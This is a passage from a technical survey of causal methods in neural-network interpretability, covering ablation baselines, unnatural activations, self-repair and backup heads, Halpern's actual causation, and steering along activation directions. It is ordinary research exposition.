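and outputs 0 on all four natural inputs, two from each class. The experimenter takes the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to a class-B input, (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0. The total is now positive, so the patch seems to show that this difference is sufficient for class A. Yet the only active unit is one that no natural member of class A activates. On the other class-B input, (0, 0, 1, 1), the patch succeeds through the first unit, which class A does use. Both patches count as successes, and the success rate gives no hint that they work differently.

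Grant and colleagues call such changes pernicious when they activate hidden pathways like the third unit. Others are harmless, for example because the next layer's weights map them to zero. The researchers found unnatural activations after three common kinds of intervention, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, but had no general way to tell which were pernicious.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether successful interventions worked by the right mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off. If a successful intervention then failed, it had depended on those pathways and so had worked by the wrong mechanism.

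Distance from natural activations at the point of intervention did not work as a warning sign that an intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On a task about "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

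Their alternative reruns the intervention while holding each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The best-performing versions scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges. They were much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, as with (0, 0) in the circle example.

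Experiments with planted pathways show that this problem can occur, but not how often. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. That test used a direction trained to produce the desired answer but kept out of the subspace most likely to carry the real signal. Ordinary patching between similar prompts therefore seems fairly safe from this problem, and trained interventions seem less safe. The true rates could be higher, because the check for out-of-range neurons can miss unnatural combinations of activations.

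### Keeping replacements natural

The *reward-lens* library flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, is above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if the effect is at least 10% of the original difference. But a large effect can be genuine, and Liu and Chen found this distance inconsistent across models and tasks. The threshold is also too low for high-dimensional activations, because a typical natural point in a 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution has a Mahalanobis distance of about 8 from the mean.

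Grant and colleagues instead change how an intervention learns its direction, adding a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. On an artificial task, this cut a measure of the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They warn that hidden pathways can still be active when this distance is smaller. The target is also an average, so it could itself lie away from the natural activations, as it would at the centre if they formed a circle.

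Modeling natural activations avoids averaging them. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, on one billion residual-stream activations. To repair an edited activation, they add noise to it and have the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. Applying this process to ordinary activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. Repairing activations after steering also made the text more fluent for the same strength of effect.

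These diffusion models treat each token's activation separately, and most cover a single middle layer, so a repaired activation can be natural by itself but inconsistent with the rest of the prompt. The network also has no natural state for "no month", which a better model of activations would not change. If the experimenter ablates the month and moves (0, 0) back onto the circle, the result is a particular month determined by the noise.

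One way around this is to train a network that does have such states. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) attaches a new output stage to a frozen network and represents each concept, such as "climb" for an aircraft, by a vector. Training pushes the vector's length towards 0 when the concept is absent and towards 1 when it is present, and a vector of length 0 adds nothing to the output. For other comparisons, a second trained model supplies realistic values for the concept with its label flipped. Absence then has a definite meaning only in the new output stage, so the method doesn't give the heads of an existing language model an "off" state.

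### Absence relative to a contrast

Another response is that a component is only ever absent relative to a contrast, so having to choose one is not a defect. In medicine, "without the drug" can mean a placebo, an older drug or no treatment, and a drug can be necessary for recovery relative to one of these but not another. Miller and colleagues take a similar view of circuits. They advise zero ablation for finding the components that make GPT-2 small output a name at all, and mean ablation for finding those that determine which of the names it outputs, so the two circuits can differ and both be correct.

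This view accounts for most of the disagreements above, including the one about the edge that carries token positions. It also explains why zero can be the right value even when it is unnatural. An engineer who plans to delete a head to save memory needs to know what the model does when that head outputs zero, even though it never does so in ordinary use. Grant and colleagues likewise hold that whether an unnatural activation is harmful depends on the claim being made.

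But stating the contrast isn't enough to support every claim. "The model uses these neurons to answer" is a claim about ordinary operation, so the contrast has to be a state that can occur in ordinary operation. The mean of the twelve months is not such a state, so it can't support the claim even when a paper reports using it.

Outsiders can't check a claim if the paper reports only "we ablated the head". Zhang and colleagues treat a circuit and its patching setting as a unit, specifying both what they replace and where the new values come from. The in-context learning study shows that papers must also report which prompts supply the values and whether those prompts share the answer. It also shows why papers should report the scores of an empty circuit and a random one beside the main result, since these scores reveal when a replacement does more than remove information. Random replacement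 values need the same care as the random seed for sampled text, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one replacement for each head and reuses it in both runs it compares.

The claim should also include the contrast, which "This head is necessary for the answer Mary" omits. A more complete version is "On 40 of 100 prompts, the model would not have answered Mary if this head had output what it outputs for three unrelated names." Someone with the model and the prompts can check whether this is true.

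## Redundant causes, backups and broken chains

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, hard enough to break it. If the rocks hit at the same moment, this is what philosophers call overdetermination, in which two or more causes act at once and each alone would have been enough. If Suzy's rock arrives a moment earlier, Billy's passes through the space where the bottle used to be. This is preemption, in which one cause acts and keeps a backup from producing the same effect. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw has a probability of necessity (PN) of 0, even when hers is the only rock that hits the bottle.

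Mueller borrows the example from the philosopher Ned Hall and describes a network version of each case. For overdetermination, he imagines two neurons that can each push a third close to its maximum, so ablating either one hardly changes the third. For preemption, he imagines a component that does its job and also triggers something that silences a second component. He writes that ordinary ablation would still find the active component, but if the backup makes up for the whole loss, ablation finds neither. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, unchanged behaviour after an intervention therefore doesn't show that a part had no role.

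### How the backup heads came to light

Wang and colleagues found preemption while checking whether they had missed any copies of the Name Mover Heads. They knocked out all three, and the average logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. They then repeated path patching in the damaged model and picked the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the output, the Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of these behave much like Name Movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of each clause.

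Suppose the damaged model still prefers "Mary" on 98 of 100 prompts that the intact model gets right. The PN of the three Name Movers together is then 0.02, and the PN of each one separately is probably lower. A head that does nothing has a PN of 0, so PN barely distinguishes the heads that wrote "Mary" from heads that didn't contribute.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a similar result on its own prompts, where removing the Name Movers lowers an average logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

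### Direct effect, total effect and repair

When Wang and colleagues first identified the Name Movers, path patching had shown that they had a large effect. The knockout showed a small one because it let later heads react, whereas path patching holds the other heads at their clean values. Causal analysis has names for these two measurements. Let Y be the logit of interest, z′ the replacement for component Z, and m the clean values of all the other components. Then

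$$\text{total effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z')) - Y$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z',\, M = m)) - Y$$

and the total effect minus the direct effect is the part due to later components. If that part offsets the direct loss, researchers call it self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct and total effects of ablating each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also harm the layers that rely on it. In the middle layers, where repair was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct loss accounted for 92% of the variance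 in the later layers' response.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect by ablating single heads on ordinary text. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. It was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

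Rushing and Nanda leave open what the "true effect" of a perfectly repaired head would be. They are less worried about the search for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and would still stand out if repair hid part of their effect. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

### What does the repairing

Some self-repair needs no other component to react. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no later components to influence, Rushing and Nanda derive

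$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's contribution falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider the figure only a rough guide.

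Other self-repair comes from components that were already counteracting the ablated one. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the model's top token, and lower it less when an earlier layer stops raising it. They call this erasure. The table compares erasure with a true backup. In both cases, component P adds 1 to a logit and a later component N responds to P.

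| | N's output in the clean run | Logit in the clean run | N's output without P | Logit without P | Total effect | Direct effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −1 | 0.7 |

The two networks have identical values on all three effect measures, and only N's output in the clean run distinguishes them. With erasure, the small total effect is accurate, because P's contribution and the response to it never add up to more than 0.3, but with a backup, the total effect understates P's contribution in the clean run, where P supplied the whole logit.

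Much of the measured self-repair seems to be reduced erasure. After ablations at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model, almost all of the response came from MLPs that erased less than they had before. In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, the neurons that repaired most also usually had a negative effect in the clean run.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, take this further. They argue that self-repair has a single explanation, a fixed influence that exists before anyone ablates anything. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of switching these core neurons off, the researchers moved them gradually from their normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to the value they take on the opposite statement (λ = −1). At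 each step they measured how much a later neuron or other direction r contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The results suggest that backups strengthen gradually as the core signal weakens. If a backup switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning the direction supported the right verdict more as the core signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B opposed the verdict by 2.1 at first and supported it by 3.9 at strong enough doses of the intervention. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads on the indirect-object task fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

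This is good evidence that many repairing components respond in proportion to what is lost, without a switch, but it doesn't show that all of them are erasers. Whether a component was opposing the answer in the clean run depends on where its line starts, not on the slope, and a backup that starts at 0 and rises steadily would also fit a line. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not carry over to other components. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

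Repair also depends on what the experimenter removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing blocks from a vision model with making meaningless changes of the same size, and finds that repair depends on what the removed block computed. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, described below, finds a similar result for sets of three heads in GPT-2 small.

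Nobody has established why models have backups. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only reason. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads respond when the same task is still undone, and that the first head to do it also outputs a signal that it is done. As evidence, they note that the backup heads move names in other kinds of text, and start doing so on this task if given the Name Movers' usual input. But the heads that copy information from the previous token don't seem to have backups, so this explanation can't apply to every head.

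### Actual causes

Niels and Iván reduce the backup problem to three nodes. A task has two halves. Node A does one half, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the other, but B₁ inhibits B₂ while it is active. If 1 means active and 0 inactive, then

$$B_2 = 1 - B_1 \qquad F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A + \max(B_1, B_2)\right)$$

and the model succeeds when F = 1.

| Intervention | B₁ | B₂ | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
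| Ablate B₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate B₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate B₁ and hold B₂ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both B₁ and B₂ have a PN of 0, although B₁ did half the task and B₂ did nothing. The last row shows how to distinguish them by keeping B₂ inactive, as it was in the clean run. The model then fails without B₁.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern built this idea into a definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. He developed the theory with Judea Pearl and revised it in 2015. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, set out the revised version. A set of variables X with actual values x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

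- X = x and the outcome both occurred.
- For some set W of other variables, changing X while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
- No smaller part of X meets both of these conditions.

B₁ is an actual cause of the model's success when B₂ is held fixed (W = {B₂}). So is A, with nothing held fixed. B₂ is not an actual cause, because changing it from 0 to 1 never makes the model fail. This is the result we wanted. McGrath and colleagues also suggest using actual causation to decide which component is responsible when another can compensate.

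Ablating B₁ has a total effect of 0, but holding B₂ at 0 also gives its direct effect, −0.5. In larger networks, however, measuring a direct effect differs from applying Halpern's definition. A direct effect is measured with everything else held fixed, so it misses components that work only through later ones. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads affect the answer by redirecting the Name Movers, so freezing the Name Movers would hide the S-Inhibition Heads' effect. Halpern's definition lets the experimenter freeze only the backups and let the rest of the chain respond.

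*Conditional Co-Ablation* does this on the indirect-object task by removing the Name Movers and freezing the heads identified as backups at their clean values. The logit difference then fell sharply. This is close to Halpern's test in a real model, except that the result is an average over prompts instead of a measurement on one prompt at a time. As in any such test, the network never reaches the resulting state by itself, because backups normally become active when a Name Mover is missing. Part of the drop could therefore be damage from unnatural activations.

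#### When only the pair passes

Suppose two neurons A₁ and A₂ are both active, and either is enough for the behaviour. Changing A₁ has no effect, whether we hold A₂ at its actual value or leave it alone, and the same is true of changing A₂, so neither neuron alone is an actual cause. Changing both stops the behaviour, and no smaller set does, so the pair is an actual cause. Halpern calls each neuron "part of a cause".

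This works when each variable has only two possible values, but the verdict can change when there are more. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, gives the example of Jane, who puts half a lethal dose of poison in Bob's drink, and Julie, who puts in a full dose. If Julie had to give either half a dose or a full one, Bob would have lived only if Jane had given nothing and Julie half, so the pair is the cause. If Julie could also have given nothing, changing her action alone would have saved him. Julie is then a cause by herself, and Jane is no longer part of any cause, although both women did the same things as before.

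Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's status should not depend on what Julie could have done instead. In a network, Julie's options correspond to the values that can replace a head's output. Suppose two heads add 0.5 and 1 along some direction, and the behaviour needs a total of at least 1. If the experimenter replaces each head's output with zero, only the larger head is an actual cause. If the experimenter uses each head's mean instead, and the means are 0 for the smaller head and 0.5 for the larger, the two heads form a joint cause. Holding facts fixed therefore solves the problem of backups, but the experimenter must still decide which value represents a head's absence.

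### Averaging over the facts held fixed

Halpern's definition gives a yes-or-no answer and requires a search through sets of facts to hold fixed. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues replace the search with an average in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026). To compute their score, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), they draw random sets of candidate causes and of facts to hold fixed, then measure how often the outcome persists when nothing is changed and disappears when the candidate is changed.

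The main example is a bank that checks a man's credit record and rejects women without checking. Alice has bad credit and is rejected. If she were a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if she had good credit, she would still have been rejected for being a woman. Gender and credit therefore both have a PN of 0. But her gender is the actual cause, because changing it gets her the loan if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. Changing her credit makes no difference, whichever facts we hold fixed.

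In a second version of the example, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and does not always follow the results. For a woman with bad credit, Urbaniak and colleagues calculate a probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) of 0.045 for gender and 0.18 for credit. Gender should score higher than credit for someone whose credit the bank never checked. They conclude that PN, PS and PNS do not account for which causal paths were active.

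That is only partly right, because extra information about Alice puts the two scores in the right order but still makes her gender look nearly irrelevant. The 0.18 is the 20% chance that the bank checks a woman, multiplied by the 90% chance that she then gets the loan. If the calculation also uses the fact that the bank did not check Alice, the PN of her credit falls to 0. But the PN of her gender stays at 0.05 or less, since a man with her credit would almost always fail the check. Her gender's role shows up only when the calculation holds fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a check.

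A network that always picks the most likely token has no such uncertainty, so the complaint fully applies to B₁ and B₂. Both have a PN of 0 because PN lets everything downstream of the intervention change. But an experimenter can also calculate PN with B₂ fixed at 0, and B₁ then has a PN of 1, so the weakness comes from what people usually leave free to change rather than from counterfactual probabilities as such.

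In a simplified version of the PCI average, we test B₁ many times and hold B₂ at its actual value in a random half of the tests. B₁ makes a difference in that half, so it scores 0.5, while B₂ scores 0. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, with suitable choices of what to sample, a candidate scores above 0 exactly when it is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

They also have a philosophical reason to prefer an average. Someone who drops a match beside a petrol pump seems more responsible for the fire than someone far away whose match lights the tail of a passing squirrel, which then runs to the pump. Halpern's definition counts both matches as causes, because for each one there is some set of facts that, when held fixed, makes the fire depend on it. An average can give less weight to unlikely circumstances like the squirrel, but the score then depends on weights the analyst chooses.

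Sampling takes less computation than a full search but can miss rare sets. In a benchmark with artificial models, the exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. With a limit of 60 minutes, PCI reached between 73 and 145 variables, and it still identified the right causes 85% of the time at 89 variables. Urbaniak and colleagues concede that in the worst case sampling takes as much computation as a full search. Backups could produce such a case. If each of eight backups could take over completely by itself, the sampler would have to hold all eight inactive before the primary component made a difference. If it holds each one with a probability of one half, it holds all eight in only one draw in 256. The shortcut that worked in their benchmark, trying only small sets of held facts, would never find this set of eight.

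Strobel and colleagues instead keep the exact definition and speed up the search. They explain a network's prediction from inputs that also affect one another, as high expenses can lead to a negative cash flow. The search can treat each variable as a candidate cause, hold it at its actual value, or leave it free to respond to the others, so 28 variables have 3²⁸ combinations, or about 23 trillion. Their algorithm calculates limits on the network's output for whole groups of combinations at once and discards any group that can't change the prediction. It found every minimal cause for models with up to 28 variables within three minutes per prediction.

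There was more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of the test cases, so a method that returns a single cause will often leave out others. These results concern inputs, not heads or neurons. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small would have about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations, and heads output vectors, while the algorithm requires yes-or-no values. For now, holding a few suspected backups fixed is more practical than searching for every actual cause inside a language model.

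### Dependence that does not pass along a chain

Redundancy can also break the link between the first and last events in a causal chain. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives.

| | Boulder rolls | Hiker ducks | Hiker survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | yes | yes |
| Without the boulder | no | no | yes |
| Without ducking | yes | no | no |

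Counterfactual dependence is not transitive, so C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. For example, a hiker ducks because of a boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. The same can happen in a network if a head activates one neuron that promotes "Mary" and another that suppresses "Mary" by the same amount. The output depends on the first neuron, and that neuron depends on the head, but ablating the head does not change the output.

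Halpern gives two conditions that together guarantee that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. Every path from A to C must go through B, and A must be able to produce every value that B can take. Mueller thinks that neurons and heads will seldom meet these conditions, because there are so many parallel paths. He suggests using the whole residual stream after a layer as B, since everything has to pass through it, but that meets only the first condition. An early head might change the stream only in ways that later layers don't use. The stream would then depend on the head and the output on the stream, but the output wouldn't depend on the head.

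Researchers often build circuits one connection at a time, working back from the output. But a series of confirmed connections doesn't show that the component at the start affects the output, so they have to test that separately.

Keeping only components that affect the answer causes the opposite problem. Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70m that continues numbered lists, for instance with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that led into this feature, so it did not show how the model recognises a sequence.

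Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. This time the circuit included features in the first layer that detect particular numbers, then features for runs of numbers in any order, and then features for increasing runs. A parallel route leads from features for commas to features for commas within lists of numbers. The search also found features for numbered citations, which probably reflect the examples used more than how the model counts. He recommends keeping some of these local connections and using more varied examples to filter out the accidental ones.

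### Has anyone found overdetermination in a language model?

Mueller argues that interpretability methods systematically miss redundant causes, but concedes that simultaneous overdetermination "has not yet been attested in large language models". He thinks components' contributions usually add up, in which case ablating any one component has a measurable effect.

Whether additive contributions count as overdetermination depends on the measure. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit difference and the rest of the model contributes −2, for a total of 4. Removing one head lowers the total to 1, and removing both lowers it to −2. Each head has an effect of 3 on the logit difference. But if the behaviour is preferring "Mary", each head has a PN of 0, because the model still prefers "Mary" without it, and only the pair is an actual cause. So for PN, which needs a yes-or-no outcome, overdetermination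 is probably common, and Mueller's concession applies only to continuous measures.

Later experiments come closer to the stricter case, in which even a continuous measure hardly changes. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model with units designed to compute logical functions. Removing a single unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, while removing a whole block of units did more harm than the sum of the effects of removing each unit separately. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues linked to the word after "an" behave similarly. Both results show that single components are dispensable, but not that any one of them would be enough alone.

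*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Finding alternatives doesn't show whether they all operate at the same time. In one experiment, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

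Huang and Wang's experiment with national flags may be the best candidate for redundant causation. In about 70% of their examples, the country portion of the activation was sufficient for the answer but not necessary, so the model had two ways to reach it. This is overdetermination if the other route already carried enough information in the clean run, and preemption if that route became active only after the researchers replaced the country portion. Freezing the other route at its clean values during the replacement would distinguish the two, because the model would keep its answer under overdetermination but not under preemption. The experimenter would have to find that route first, since freezing everything downstream would also block the path being tested.

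### Does a backup belong in the circuit?

The 2022 completeness criterion requires the circuit to include the backup, B₂. The circuit {A, B₁} does the whole task, but ablating B₁ lowers the circuit's score to 0.5 while the full model still scores 1. The circuit {A, B₂} is just as faithful, even though B₂ does nothing in the intact model, because running the circuit alone ablates B₁ and so activates B₂. Faithfulness alone could therefore lead a researcher to include the backup and leave out the component the intact model uses.

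Including backups is also useful in practice. Someone who wants to stop a model from doing something has to disable them, and someone who wants to predict how the model will behave after damage has to know about them. A fully inactive backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in every measurement of the intact model, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much the effect of ablating each head grows once the Name Movers are removed. This ranks a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

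The case against including backups in a circuit is that they did not produce the answer. B₂ is not an actual cause of the model's success, just as Billy's rock did not break the bottle. It is also hard to say where to stop, because each backup stands in only for particular components. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method ranked the known backups slightly below chance. Each new set of removed heads may therefore reveal different backups, and those may have backups of their own. A circuit that listed them all could grow to include much of the model, just to cover failures that never happen in ordinary use.

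Niels and Iván call including inactive backups a design decision that can be argued either way. The choice is less open once the claim about the circuit is specific. Inactive backups don't belong in the claim "these heads produced the answer Mary", but they have to be included in the claim "the model can't produce the answer without these heads". The 26-head circuit mixes the two claims, because eight of its heads are there mainly for what they do when others are missing. It would be clearer to list those eight separately, as the heads that take over when the three Name Movers are ablated.

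## Directions and subspaces as causes

An experimenter can intervene on an activation's coordinate along a direction just as on a head's output, because both are variables. Researchers looked early on for directions for sentiment and truth in language models, and others have since reported directions for refusal, output language and medical diagnoses. The architecture fixes which heads exist, but an activation space contains infinitely many directions, which leaves the experimenter with the problem of choosing one.

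### Removing, adding and swapping

Let h be an activation and d a unit vector, so that h · d is the coordinate of h along d. The table shows four ways to change this coordinate. In the example, h is (5, 0) and d is (0.6, 0.8), so the coordinate is 3. The average activation m has a coordinate of 2, and the activation h′ from another input has a coordinate of −1.

| Operation | Formula | Result | New coordinate |
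|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | h − (h · d)d | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Remove around the mean | h − ((h − m) · d)d | (4.4, −0.8) | 2 |
| Add, with α = 2 | h + αd | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 |
| Swap with h′ | h + ((h′ − h) · d)d | (2.6, −3.2) | −1 |

All four interventions leave the part of h perpendicular to d unchanged. Removal tests necessity, like PN, because the experimenter starts from a run that shows the behaviour and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Adding tests sufficiency in the sense of PS, because the rest of the model keeps running. Swapping can test either, depending on whether the experimenter uses it for noising or denoising.

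Plain removal of a direction corresponds to zero ablation, and removal around the mean corresponds to mean ablation. If every activation's coordinate along the direction is between 9 and 11, with a mean of 10, plain removal moves each activation by about 10, even though their coordinates differ by at most 2. Removal around the mean moves each activation by at most 1.

Suppose the output is simply y = w · h for some fixed vector w. The operations then change y by

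$$\text{add: } \alpha\,(w \cdot d) \qquad \text{remove: } -(h \cdot d)(w \cdot d) \qquad \text{swap: } \big((h' - h) \cdot d\big)(w \cdot d)$$

Here w · d is how strongly the output responds to movement along d. The effect of adding depends only on this number and the α the experimenter picks. The effects of removing and swapping depend on w · d and on how far the activations extend along d. Real networks are not linear, but these formulas explain many of the conflicting results below.

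### Subspaces and the circuit criteria

A concept may need more than one direction. Let P be the rank-r projection onto a subspace spanned by r perpendicular directions, so Ph is the part of h inside the subspace. The three circuit criteria then apply to the subspace as follows.

| Circuit criterion | Test on a subspace | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | keep only the subspace | m + P(h − m) |
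| Completeness, as a removal test | remove the subspace | h − P(h − m) |
| Minimality | reduce the rank until the behaviour breaks | the first formula, with smaller r |

The translation is loose. Experimenters usually apply these formulas at one layer and a few token positions while everything else runs normally, so a good score for keeping only the subspace is closer to PS than to the faithfulness of a whole circuit. The 2022 version of completeness would also require testing every smaller subspace K inside the chosen one, and even a plane contains infinitely many lines, whereas a circuit of 26 heads has a finite number of subsets.

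Minimality is also harder to define, because a subspace has no fixed parts. If y = h₁ + h₂, then y depends only on the coordinate along (1, 1)/√2, so a single direction is enough, even though removing either h₁ or h₂ changes the output. A fair test of rank therefore has to consider rotated directions as well as the original axes. Some concepts do need two dimensions. If the months lie on a circle, as in the earlier example, the coordinate cos θ alone can't distinguish February from December.

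Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removed many directions at once, using the sparse-autoencoder features that were active both when a model answered a question directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. Subtracting these shared features from the direct run substantially lowered the probability of the answer. Subtracting the same number of other active features hardly changed it, even when the researchers matched the two subtractions in size. To check completeness, they removed random extra features along with the shared ones, which had almost no additional effect. This check is weak if removing the shared features alone already eliminates most of the answer's probability, because removing more features could then lower it only slightly.

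They contrast their test with earlier work that inserted reasoning features into a direct run, which is a test of sufficiency.

### When adding and removing disagree

Adding a direction can change the behaviour even when removing it does little, for at least three reasons. The output may respond to a direction that the model never uses, so that w · d is large but h · d is always close to 0. The concept may also be present elsewhere, such as along another direction, at another token position or in a later layer that writes it again. Or the experimenter may have changed the coordinate by far more than it ever varies naturally.

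The reverse can happen too, as with the AND gate, where removing one input stops the output but restoring that input alone doesn't bring it back. Adding an unnaturally large value to an input can hide this. If the gate computes ReLU(x + y − 1) and both inputs are 0, adding 1 to x leaves the output at 0, but adding 2 raises it to 1, which would make x look sufficient by itself.

#### Output language

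*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) describes a search for directions that control which language a model writes in. The main experiments used Qwen 3.5-2B, a 24-layer model. Srivastav collected activations for 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. At each layer, the language axis was the component that best separated the two languages. Srivastav then pushed activations along this axis, scaling the pushes so that a strength of 1 equals the average gap between the two languages.

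The table gives the share of Chinese characters in the output after pushes at layer 18.

| Prompts and push | No push | Language axis | Random direction, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts, towards Chinese | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese prompts, towards English | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

This is strong evidence that the direction matters, not just the size of the push. However, when Srivastav removed the axis around the mean in the early and middle layers, the share on Chinese prompts stayed at 0.890. Only removal at the last layer lowered it, to 0.176, and the model then mostly switched to English. In Llama-3.2-1B, removal at the last layer reduced the share from 0.934 to 0.26. Srivastav concludes that the representation of language is partially redundant.

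The size of the change could also explain much of this. The calibration data contain as many English sentences as Chinese ones, so the mean lies halfway between the two languages. Removal therefore moves an average Chinese activation by half the gap, like a push of strength 0.5. The successful pushes at layers 17 to 20 had strengths between 2 and 5, but at the last layer a push of 0.5 was enough to make 98% of the output on English prompts Chinese, so the last layer may respond to smaller changes. Comparing removal with a push of 0.5 at the same layer would help distinguish this explanation from redundancy.

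The result of the removal at the last layer is also less secure than the results of the pushes, because the random controls match only the pushes. Srivastav describes the last layers as fragile and English as the models' default. If both are true, general damage to the last layer might also produce English.

The pushes could also change the content of the output, as well as its language. For a Chinese news item about Bob Dylan, the unmodified model correctly wrote that Dylan had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. After a push of strength 2 towards English at layer 18, the model wrote that Dylan never won it. The best layers for pushing also depended on the languages. Pushing from English to Chinese hardly worked at layer 12, while pushing from English to Spanish worked best at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21.

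#### Medical diagnoses and four controls

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used a wider set of controls. They studied 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and 8,617 hospital discharge notes, each labelled with one of 17 broad groups of diagnoses, called chapters. They found each chapter's direction by averaging sparse-autoencoder features over its notes and subtracting the average over all other notes. This adapts Marks and Tegmark's method for finding truth directions, which used raw activations.

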